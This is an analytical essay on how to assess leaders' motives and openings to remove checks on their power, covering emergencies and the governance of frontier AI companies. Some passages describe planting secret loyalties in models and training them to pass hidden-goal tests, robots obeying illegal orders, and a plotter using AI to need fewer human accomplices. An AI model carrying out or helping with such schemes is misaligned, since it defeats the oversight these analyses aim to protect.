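Leaders rarely take psychological tests, so researchers assess them from a distance, using speeches, interviews, annual reports and the opinions of experts. Most of these methods predict outcomes such as wars or company takeovers. Few studies have examined whether a leader will try to remove the checks on their own power, which is the question that matters most here.

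### Counting power in speeches

The psychologist David Winter counts the images of power in a leader's words. He sets out the rules in *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?* (Winter, 2011), a profile of Barack Obama. A phrase counts if it describes forceful action, an attempt to persuade or control people, help that nobody asked for, an act that stirs strong emotions in others, or concern for reputation. Winter compares presidents by scoring their first inaugural addresses. Obama's had 13.78 power images per thousand words, about two standard deviations above the average for presidents since 1901.

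Among US presidents, Winter found that power imagery correlated at 0.55 with the country entering a war during the president's time in office and at 0.41 with historians' ratings of presidential greatness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 30% for war entry and 17% for greatness.

A high score is associated with both wars and greatness, so it doesn't single out dangerous leaders. The American record also can't show whether a high score predicts that a leader will seize power, because no president has done so. In an early use of the method, which Time magazine reported, Richard Donley and Winter scored twelve presidents from Theodore Roosevelt to Richard Nixon. Roosevelt, Kennedy, Truman and Johnson scored highest on power. Nixon, who later resigned over the Watergate cover-up, scored highest on the need for achievement instead.

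The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed leadership trait analysis, which scores leaders on seven traits: need for power, belief in their ability to control events, self-confidence, distrust of others, bias towards their own group, complexity of thought, and focus on tasks rather than relationships. She prefers interviews to speeches because leaders have less time to prepare their answers. Coders count words and phrases that indicate each trait. For belief in control, they calculate how often a speaker's verbs show the speaker or their group taking responsibility for an action.

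Hermann expects leaders who score high on both need for power and belief that they can control events to challenge the constraints they face, which is close to what an analyst of power seizures wants to know. But researchers have mostly tested her method on foreign policy. Stephen Dyson, for example, found that Tony Blair scored high on both traits, and Dyson used the scores to help explain Britain's part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Despite those scores, Blair left office in 2007 after pressure from his own party.

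### Chief executives and presidents

Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. In *It's all about me* (2007), they measured narcissism by how prominently chief executives appeared in annual report photographs and press releases, how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews, and their pay relative to the next-best-paid executive. The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but did about as well on average as the others.

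These measures partly reflect how much power a chief executive already has. Someone who dominates the board can get a larger salary and a larger photograph, so the score mixes means with motive. A founder who takes a small salary because they own a lot of shares might score too low.

The most relevant evidence comes from Ignacio Arana Araya, a political scientist who studied 302 presidents in Latin American countries other than Mexico between 1945 and 2012. He reports on the JOP Blog that 31 of them, or about 10%, tried to get around their term limits. They made 40 attempts and succeeded in 29. At his request, 361 experts rated the personalities of 152 of the presidents.

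The predicted chance of an attempt rose from 0.2% for the least dominant presidents to 16.3% for the most dominant, those most inclined to outdo others and impose their will. It was 1.4% for presidents with a lot of political experience and 9% for those with none. Dominant and inexperienced presidents were a problem where they had strong legislative powers, led new parties and faced courts that were not fully independent.

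Even among the most dominant presidents, about five in six would not be expected to make an attempt. The ratings may also be biased, because an expert who knows that a president clung to office may rate him as more dominant for that reason. Arana Araya reports that his results hold up after statistical corrections for this kind of problem. According to *Identifying Autocratizers with Ignacio Arana Araya* (Marcellus, 2026), Arana Araya's new book associates a different pair of traits, risk-taking and assertiveness, with formally expanding presidential powers. A single score for "ambition" would miss this distinction.

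### How much should one piece of evidence count?

An analyst can weigh evidence about motive with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the person is a power-seeker, divided by the probability of seeing it if they aren't. Here a power-seeker is someone who would remove the checks on their own power if they had the chance. The rule is:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

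Suppose 10% of leaders are power-seekers, so the odds that a given leader is one are 1 to 9. If the leader makes a statement that power-seekers are twice as likely to make as other leaders, the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If the leader instead does something that power-seekers are nine times as likely to do, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. The table uses invented percentages to show where such ratios might come from.

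| Evidence | Power-seekers | Others | Likelihood ratio | Estimate rises or falls from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that checks on power matter | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Says that checks get in the way | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| Removes a check on their own power | 45% | 5% | 9 | 50% |
| Accepts a new check that others can enforce | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 2% |

Praising checks on power is easy for a power-seeker and may win trust, so almost everyone does it and it is almost useless as evidence of intent. Few power-seekers would accept a check that works, because they want to escape control. Leaders who don't want more power seldom have a reason to remove a check, so removing one is strong evidence of ambition for power.

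If the starting estimate is 10%, the rise to 16.3% in Arana Araya's figures corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so even the highest possible dominance rating is weaker evidence than the statement in the second row. The fall to 0.2% corresponds to a ratio of about 1 to 55. The comparison is rough, because the 10% is a simple count and the other figures come from a statistical model, but it suggests that a dominance rating is more useful for clearing people than for accusing them.

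Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Davidson told Filan that a head of state who carries out an executive coup typically fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists step by step, and that it can be hard to say when the old order ended. He called Venezuela the best example. Each step may have a plausible excuse. If a leader takes five steps, each twice as likely from a power-seeker as from anyone else, a 10% probability that the leader is a power-seeker rises to 78% (odds of 32 to 9).

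That calculation assumes the five steps are independent. If they all have the same innocent explanation, such as a court reform that the leader's party promised before the election, they may together count for little more than one step. The same is true of five quotations from one speech. An analyst who collects only a leader's most alarming remarks will also overestimate the odds, because the ratio should depend on how much the leader said in total.

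### What leaders have said

Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. The remark belongs in the first row of the table because it could come from someone who sincerely worries about concentrated power or from someone who wants to be trusted with it.

Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, makes a similar point about Amodei's essay of September 2026, which called for independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. Kinzinger thinks that might be a good idea, but notes that large companies can afford such a rule more easily than small competitors. Anthropic also committed to having evaluators without waiting for a law, according to the news agency ANI. That commitment is better evidence than the remark if the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's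 permission, and much weaker evidence if Anthropic can remove them.

In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with AI, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, but he was back within five days and most of the directors who had removed him left. His return is evidence that the check was weak. His motives are harder to infer from it, because most of the staff had threatened to leave unless he returned, and a law firm later reviewed the events and concluded that his conduct didn't require his removal.

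In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements could cost departing employees their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this and was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Agreements like these can silence the people best placed to report an abuse of power. But companies also use them to protect their reputations, so they are probably only weak evidence that a company's leaders want power.

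Axios reported in September 2026 that Trump had dismissed calls for AI guardrails and said the only guardrail needed was a "strong and smart" president. A leader who dislikes checks is more likely to say this than one who values them. But he was arguing against rules for AI companies, not against courts or elections, and a president who simply opposed regulation might say the same. The remark therefore fits the second row better than the third.

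Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord covers the companies, so it is weak evidence of whether he would accept checks on the presidency.

### What leaders have done

Musk has personally intervened in the political answers of Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. When a user asked it in 2025 to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns, according to WUSF (2025).

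The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under xAI's successive instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that some of the changes came directly after complaints from Musk. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). SpaceDaily reports that in a test by the news agency AFP, Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering some questions but not most.

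Musk and xAI say they are correcting a bias. A company spokesperson says in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that Grok pursues "maximum truth" while a "woke mind virus" has damaged its rivals. Musk's complaint has some support. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that when the Post tested six leading models in 2026, OpenAI's gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40%, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27%.

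Musk may not be behind every change to Grok. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused him or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that an xAI engineer told users the company had reverted it at once and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

A model's political slant on its own is poor evidence of its owner's motives. International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes an October 2026 study that made models choose a candidate in nearly 500 races. OpenAI's model chose Democrats 97% of the time. OpenAI objected that its consumer app declines to make such choices.

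Musk's personal intervention is more informative about ambition, but newspaper owners have long imposed their opinions on their papers without trying to take over a state. The intervention may be better evidence about means, because it shows that one person can change overnight the answers a widely used AI system gives, though xAI publishes Grok's instructions, which is how users found the change in February. Musk's 2017 emails about controlling OpenAI can also be read in more than one way.

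In March 2018 China's National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit of two consecutive terms for the president, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on after 2023. Chinese officials said the change brought the presidency into line with Xi's two more powerful posts, as leader of the Communist Party and of its military commission, neither of which has a term limit. The Financial Times reported that Xi told foreign visitors he opposed lifelong rule. He began a third term as president in March 2023.

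Xi could have kept his two main posts without ending the presidential term limit, so the change removed less of a check than it would have in a country where the president holds the real power. But he would have had little need for it if he planned to leave the presidency in 2023. Among the words and acts of the five leaders discussed here, it is the strongest evidence of ambition for power, because it removed a formal limit on his own time in office.

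Changing a term limit doesn't always mean that a leader intends to stay for good. Arana Araya lists Xi alongside both Vladimir Putin and Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who secured a 1997 change to Brazil's constitution that let presidents serve a second consecutive term. Cardoso won that second term and left when it ended. The change loosened Brazil's limit, whereas China's congress removed China's limit entirely.

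### Why the judge may be wrong

Almost everyone who reaches the top of a government or large company is ambitious. If 99% of power-seekers and 90% of other leaders are ambitious, learning that a leader is ambitious raises the estimated chance that they are a power-seeker only from 10% to 11%. Winter's scores for the 2008 presidential campaign show how common high scores can be. Seven candidates, including Dennis Kucinich, a prominent opponent of the Iraq war, averaged 15.13 power images per thousand words, more than Obama's inaugural address.

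How strong a person's power motive appears also depends on the comparison group. Obama's speech announcing his candidacy had 11.24 power images per thousand words, not far below the rate in his inaugural address. But he scored slightly below average among the 2008 candidates and far above average among presidents.

Leaders often don't write their own speeches. Obama's chief speechwriter, Jon Favreau, wrote most of his major ones, including the inaugural address. Winter replies that Obama chose Favreau because he could express Obama's thoughts, and that they passed the draft back and forth four or five times. A writer's favourite word can still change a score. John McCain's 2008 convention speech scored 17.26, nearly twice Obama's, largely because he kept repeating "fight".

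Motives can also change with office and events. Winter found that Bill Clinton's drive for power had grown while that of his rival Bob Dole had weakened, according to University of Michigan News' *Political psychologist analyzes what makes Bill and Bob run*. Motives can shift within weeks during a crisis. *War Motives*, a set of slides on this research, subtracts the score for friendly imagery from the score for power imagery in messages between governments. In British and German messages, the difference rose from -8.33 to 3.33 in July 1914 as war approached. In American and Soviet messages, it fell from 10.67 to -10.50 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. A leader's old speeches may therefore be weak evidence of what they would want during a race to build powerful AI.

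None of these methods can diagnose anyone. Chatterjee and Hambrick measured the self-regard of chief executives, not a mental disorder, and the American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to offer a professional opinion on public figures they haven't examined. A motive score based on something the person did, such as removing a term limit, is easier to defend than one based on a psychological label.

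Partisanship can affect every step. When researchers asked 160 people in the American Midwest about Obama, some called him trustworthy and others dishonest. An analyst can reduce this bias by having other people score speeches with the names removed, and by setting the likelihood ratio for a type of act before checking which leaders have done it. Someone who thinks a Chinese leader who seeks power is nine times as likely to abolish a term limit as one who doesn't should use the same ratio for a leader they voted for.

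## What gives an actor an opening?

Openings are easier to observe than motives. An analyst can find out whether a country's courts overrule its government, or whether outsiders know how an AI company uses its newest model, without guessing at anyone's ambitions. Some openings, such as a weak legislature or an unclear law, last for years. Others appear suddenly with a war, a pandemic, an economic crash, a disputed election or a jump in AI capability.

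A sudden opening may matter only where a long-standing one already exists, so Belkin and Schofer left short-term triggers out of their index of coup risk.

### Openings that last for years

Secrecy about how AI companies use their own systems gives those companies an ongoing opening to gain power. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their best systems for their own use, which they call "internal deployment". A company that automates its own research can extend its lead, and rivals learn little from a system that isn't released. Stix and colleagues warn that such a company could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. Makers of new pesticides and people who handle dangerous pathogens must follow rules even before they sell anything, but Stix and colleagues found almost no equivalent for AI.

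They also read more than 20 American and European laws and bills to see whether rules on "deploying" AI cover internal use. Most could be read that way, but a company could argue for the narrower reading and keep running the system in the meantime. Officials can exploit unclear law in the same way. Two courts disagreed about whether the US government could exclude Anthropic, and the company was shut out of some contracts while the courts considered the question.

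Emergency rule can also become a lasting opening if governments use it often enough. Tobin (2026) describes it as increasingly normal across the Americas, partly because it lets presidents get around slow legislatures. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, Hungary was under successive states of emergency from 2015, first over migration, then over COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Viktor Orbán's government said it needed the powers to protect the country, but the institute found that the government often used them for unrelated purposes.

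### Do emergencies help leaders remove checks?

In a state of emergency, a government can do things that the law normally forbids, such as ruling by decree. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, after accounting for other influences such as economic development and inequality. They measured erosion with ratings by country experts from V-Dem, a research institute. The ratings show 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or broke down, according to *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study.

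The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5%. Most emergencies therefore pass without lasting damage. They are also common. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that had one between 1985 and 2014.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney put the increase at 59% for the same number of countries over the same years, so the figure probably depends on choices in the analysis. They also reported that 86% of declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. But about three quarters of all declines in democracies since 1900 ended that way, so the emergency may have added little once a decline had begun.

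It is harder to tell whether emergencies cause the erosion. The earlier paper compares an emergency to a fever, which can be both a symptom of an illness and a danger in itself. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as part of that plan, and the riots or terrorism that prompted the declaration may damage democracy on their own.

Storms are a cleaner test because governments can't cause them. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022), in *Storm Autocracies*, compared island countries that were hit by storms with those that were not, between 1950 and 2020. A country's score on a standard scale of democracy fell by about 4% in the year after a storm. Their explanation is that people accept tighter control in return for disaster relief. In 1930 a hurricane killed about 2,000 people in the Dominican Republic three and a half weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president.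 Congress suspended constitutional guarantees, and Trujillo kept the country under martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. But he was a former army chief who had come to power through a violent election, so the storm probably sped up a dictatorship that was already developing.

Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found nearly the opposite in 170 countries between 1960 and 2019. Freedom of expression and civil society participation briefly improved after a disaster. Their example is Mexico, where the government's poor response to the 1985 earthquake brought unprecedented criticism and helped opposition groups gain recognition. A disaster can evidently create an opening for a ruler's opponents as well as the ruler.

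The kind of crisis may explain much of the disagreement. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, studied established democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that declines in democracy were associated with emergencies declared over domestic events caused by people, but not with those declared over natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers alone are not enough to damage democracy. One possible reason is that a flood gives a leader extra powers but no enemy to blame. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent, the opposition could investigate the government, and the constitution had well-designed emergency rules. This supports the idea that sudden openings, such as emergencies, depend on standing ones, such as weak courts.

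Turkey had both kinds. After soldiers failed to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in 2016, he declared an emergency to "root out the virus" he blamed for the coup attempt. According to Good Authority, the government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs over the next two years. Voters approved a presidential constitution in 2017, while the emergency was still in force. But the decline began before the emergency. Erdoğan's party had been placing loyal people in the police and civil service for years, as the Israel Democracy Institute points out.

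### How a crisis could weaken control of AI

Forethought describes how a military emergency could leave a gap in AI systems' instructions. As tension with a rival country rises, officials buy robots to replace soldiers and want them in service quickly. The head of state, who commands the armed forces, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. The gap does no harm as long as his orders are legal, and ordinary tests might not reveal it. When he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

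Emergency buying adds another weakness, because one company may provide most of the systems if officials skip competition between suppliers. Forethought warns that designers in a hurry would reuse the same software across many weapons, so someone who found a few flaws could disable or take over most of them. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

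Some of what a government buys in an emergency will outlast the emergency. For example, a surveillance system bought during a wave of attacks can keep working after the decree that justified it expires. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy more by expanding the state's capacity for repression and encouraging populist politics than through emergency powers themselves.

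A jump in AI capability could itself be the crisis that gives an actor an opening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "filled with far more risks". AI could speed up research far more than it speeds up people or institutions, which have notice periods, hearings and fixed sessions.

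Rapid AI progress would favour anyone who can decide alone. If a new capability arrives in March and a legislature needs six months to pass a law about it, a president or chief executive has until September to use it. AI advisers could help legislators too, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the speed of human thought and institutional schedules would still slow their decisions.

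### Checks in force in late 2026

Most of the new rules on frontier AI apply to companies, and some are only promises. The table lists them alongside an American law that applies to the president.

| Check | Whom it binds | What it could help stop | Who could drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (September 2026) | The six companies that signed, by promise only | Secret misuse by a company's leaders, if outside auditors can see internal use | Any company, at will |
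| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Sale of a model with serious risks that the company hasn't dealt with | EU legislators |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large frontier developers | Hiding dangers from internal use, or punishing staff who report them | State legislators or Congress |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Hiding serious safety incidents | State legislators or Congress |
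| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president | An emergency that Congress wants to end | Congress, by repeal |

The EU AI Act has the strongest rules for companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company might argue that the rules don't cover a model it uses only internally. The Act also exempts AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where a head of state would be most dangerous.

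SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, and a chief executive could gain illegitimate control of a government without causing a disaster of that kind. New York's law will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, but this would only help if the company recognised an executive's misconduct as an incident. The 2025 version of another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI companies, which would give those companies some protection from lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, so a company could avoid the scrutiny by not seeking it.

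None of these company rules prevents a president from misusing AI. The National Emergencies Act lets Congress vote to end an emergency the president has declared, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Congress voted to end it, he vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. The president is also subject to the Constitution and the courts, but a court may take months to rule.

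Contracts may be the only AI-specific check on governments. Forethought argues that a supplier's terms of service are harder to remove than a government's internal rules, because the government can't change those terms on its own. The Anthropic dispute only partly supports this, because the Department of War could turn to other suppliers. A restriction on government use of AI works only if every capable supplier insists on it.

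### Does an opening create a motive?

If Forethought is right that many people would seize power only when an opening appeared, a safeguard could prevent most attempts even if a determined person could remove it.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a person would gain V by taking power and lose C by trying and failing. The attempt looks worthwhile if the chance of success, p, satisfies

p × V > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (V + C)

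A determined person with V = 8 and C = 2 acts when the chance of success is above 20%. An opportunist with V = 2 and C = 3 acts only when it is above 60%. Suppose that 1,000 senior people include 10 determined ones and 90 opportunists, and the rest would never try. If weak oversight gives each of them a 70% chance of success, 100 people are willing to act. If better oversight cuts the chance to 30%, only the 10 determined people are.

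Screening people for ambition helps much less in this example. Even a perfect test for determined power-seekers would leave 90 opportunists in their posts. They might have said and done nothing suspicious, because they never had a reason to consider a coup. Closing the opening protects against them without anyone having to identify them.

In the model, an opening changes what people do but not what they want. Djuve and Knutsen similarly think economic crises give leaders leeway to change the regime in a direction they already preferred. But an opening can also create a new desire, as when a leader with no wish to rule alone sees a rival about to gain emergency powers. In either case, an analyst who scores motive in calm times will score it too low.

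The evidence from coups is mixed on whether most plotters were opportunists. If they were, rulers who made success less likely should have faced fewer attempts, but Powell's thesis and his later article differ on whether rival forces had that effect. Senior officials and company executives have more to lose than most soldiers, so they may be more sensitive to the odds, but nobody has tested this.

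### Planners who make their own openings

Some leaders create the crisis that gives them an opening. Bryan Rooney's dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, covers emergency provisions in democracies since 1816, including 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments. He found that strong emergency powers give leaders a reason to provoke conflicts so that they can use those powers. To separate cause from effect, he used the specificity of a constitution as an instrumental variable for the strength of its emergency powers. This works only if specificity affects conflict solely through emergency powers, which is hard to prove.

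In November 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged Yoon with sending drones over Pyongyang the previous year to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, which he denied. When he declared martial law, he ordered soldiers to seize the National Assembly and the election commission. Crowds and parliamentary staff got in their way, and some of the security forces hesitated, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

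A planner can also widen a legal opening before using it. Orbán's government amended Hungary's emergency provisions repeatedly, starting early in its time in power. In Venezuela in 1999, Hugo Chávez called a referendum on a new constitution, although the existing one gave him no authority to call it. He argued that all constitutional power came from the people, and they voted heavily in favour. Forethought imagines a head of state who uses AI to carry out a cyberattack on his own country, blames a foreign power and then claims emergency powers.

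Closing openings won't stop such people, but it forces them to take extra steps, some of them visible. An executive who must first dismiss an auditor, change a law or replace a judge gives others time to react and the evidence of motive that is hardest to explain away, whereas one who needs only to give an order reveals nothing until it is too late. How much time others get depends on who can remove the safeguard. A chief executive may be able to cancel a company policy in an afternoon, but repealing a statute usually takes a public vote.

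## How do the leaders of frontier AI companies score?

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have unusual means and ongoing opportunity to concentrate power, but no legal authority to use force. AI companies wrote most of the checks on their own chief executives, so it matters a great deal who can change those checks.

### Means, motive and opportunity

A chief executive's main advantage is being able to use AI systems before anyone outside the company has seen them. Davidson told Filan that a company gets this exclusive access by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in an AI project to get it. The company also decides how to train each model. Davidson thinks the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty are those who fine-tune a model's personality and goals, especially if they can read the code of the team that tests for hidden goals, because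 they could then train the model to pass the tests.

Frontier AI companies have less control over their computing power than they appear to. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. A company that leases its chips depends on owners who could switch them off. Google and Meta are less exposed to this risk because they own many of their data centres. The leaders of all five companies still score close to zero on armed force and legal authority.

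The leaders' motives are mixed and hard to establish. The words and actions of Altman, Amodei and Musk are consistent with wanting influence, and sometimes with fearing someone else's, but this is weak evidence of whether any of them would break the law to rule. Davidson thinks chief executives are much more likely to want somewhat more power than to commit a flagrant betrayal, so an analyst should score the two motives separately and give gaining influence a higher score than seizing a state.

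These leaders' opportunity comes mostly from secrecy about how their companies use AI internally. If some of the most capable systems are only ever used inside the companies that built them, as Stix and colleagues expect, nearly everyone who could notice a leader misusing those systems will work for that leader.

### Who can overrule a chief executive?

The table compares who chooses each company's directors, since directors are the people who can lawfully dismiss a chief executive.

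| Company | Who chooses the directors | Could they dismiss an unwilling chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Yes, but the 2023 attempt failed within days |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders have most of the votes on the rest | Yes, but nobody has tried |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet | Yes, if Page and Brin don't object |
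| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Only until he replaced them |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Only until he replaced them |

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of its AI lab, Hassabis, are employees who could lose their jobs. Zuckerberg and Musk control enough votes to elect the boards that supervise them. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, but its new shareholders can't outvote Musk.

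In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves.

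Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate, and it changed when the company sold shares in November 2026. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, confirms that the trust can now elect and remove a majority of directors. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors it elects could.

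The filing also gave the seven co-founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This was the first time Anthropic's leaders had held extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven decide how to cast those votes. Unlike Zuckerberg, who can decide alone, Amodei therefore needs three of his co-founders to agree with him.

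Before the filing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Under the new structure, outside investors can no longer do this alone, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust is therefore a stronger check on one rogue founder than on a founding team with its staff's support.

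Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Concentrating votes protects the company from shareholders who want it to cut corners on safety, and that pressure could be strong with $69.8 billion in bills due in a year. But it leaves fewer people able to stop the founders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors.

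Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That may be less of a problem for preventing power grabs than for preventing technical accidents, because people with company board experience can recognize self-dealing. They would still need someone to tell them how the company uses its unreleased models.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

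On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do this. OpenAI's non-profit board had a duty to its mission, not to investors, and Altman had no block of votes to use against the board.

The directors gave few details and lost control within three days. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed it and said he regretted his part. Late on Tuesday Altman reached a deal to return, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

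The board had the legal authority, but other people controlled the staff, the money and the computers. Employees were in the position of Singh's uncommitted commanders. Each had more reason to sign once it was clear that most colleagues would, because a company that had lost nearly everyone was not worth staying at. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, and the crisis put the sale at risk.

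The case doesn't prove that a board can never win. The law firm that found no need for Altman's removal also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. Bret Taylor, who became chair, replied that the review had found that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not prompted the dismissal. Directors with public evidence of an attempted power grab might have kept much more of the staff, and Microsoft might not have wanted to help.

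### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees can also act against their leaders. Davidson thinks a company could not keep a coup secret by telling its staff to stay quiet, because employees belong to the wider society and would talk about something so remarkable. Employees who change companies also spread technical knowledge, which makes it harder for one company to get far ahead.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa write in an Indian Express column that researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his warning. They argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something is going wrong.

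Coxon's resignation shows that staff at a leading company can criticise it openly and be heard. But he was complaining about a race that everyone could already see, and a secret plan would be harder to report. Employees who don't know about the plan can't object to it, and those who resign in protest can no longer see what the company does next.

Days after the resignation, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay that called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and for the industry to coordinate its pace and governments to cooperate. ANI reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei went further, promising to take as long as necessary over new systems and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not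 to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The filing is more guarded, and Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

Evaluators would limit a chief executive only if they checked how the company uses its own models. Tests for dangerous skills wouldn't show that a leader had set a million copies of a safe model to work on a private project. Davidson proposes monitoring how people inside the companies use large amounts of computing power, including uses management has approved, since an executive's misuse would probably have official approval. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies set tiers of access to their internal systems and create a board to oversee how staff use them. An evaluator with the access records could see whether one person was exempt from the tiers.

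### If AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that a company needs its researchers. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. As AI systems do more of the work, fewer people know what a company is building, and losing them hurts the company less.

A secret project is less likely to leak if it needs fewer people. Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If the project needs 50 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. If AI systems do most of the work and five people are enough, the chance falls to 23%, and with two people it is about 10%. A careful plotter would also choose the people least likely to talk, which would lower the chance further. Developers could train AI systems to report wrongdoing, but the plotter may be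 the one who decides how to train them.

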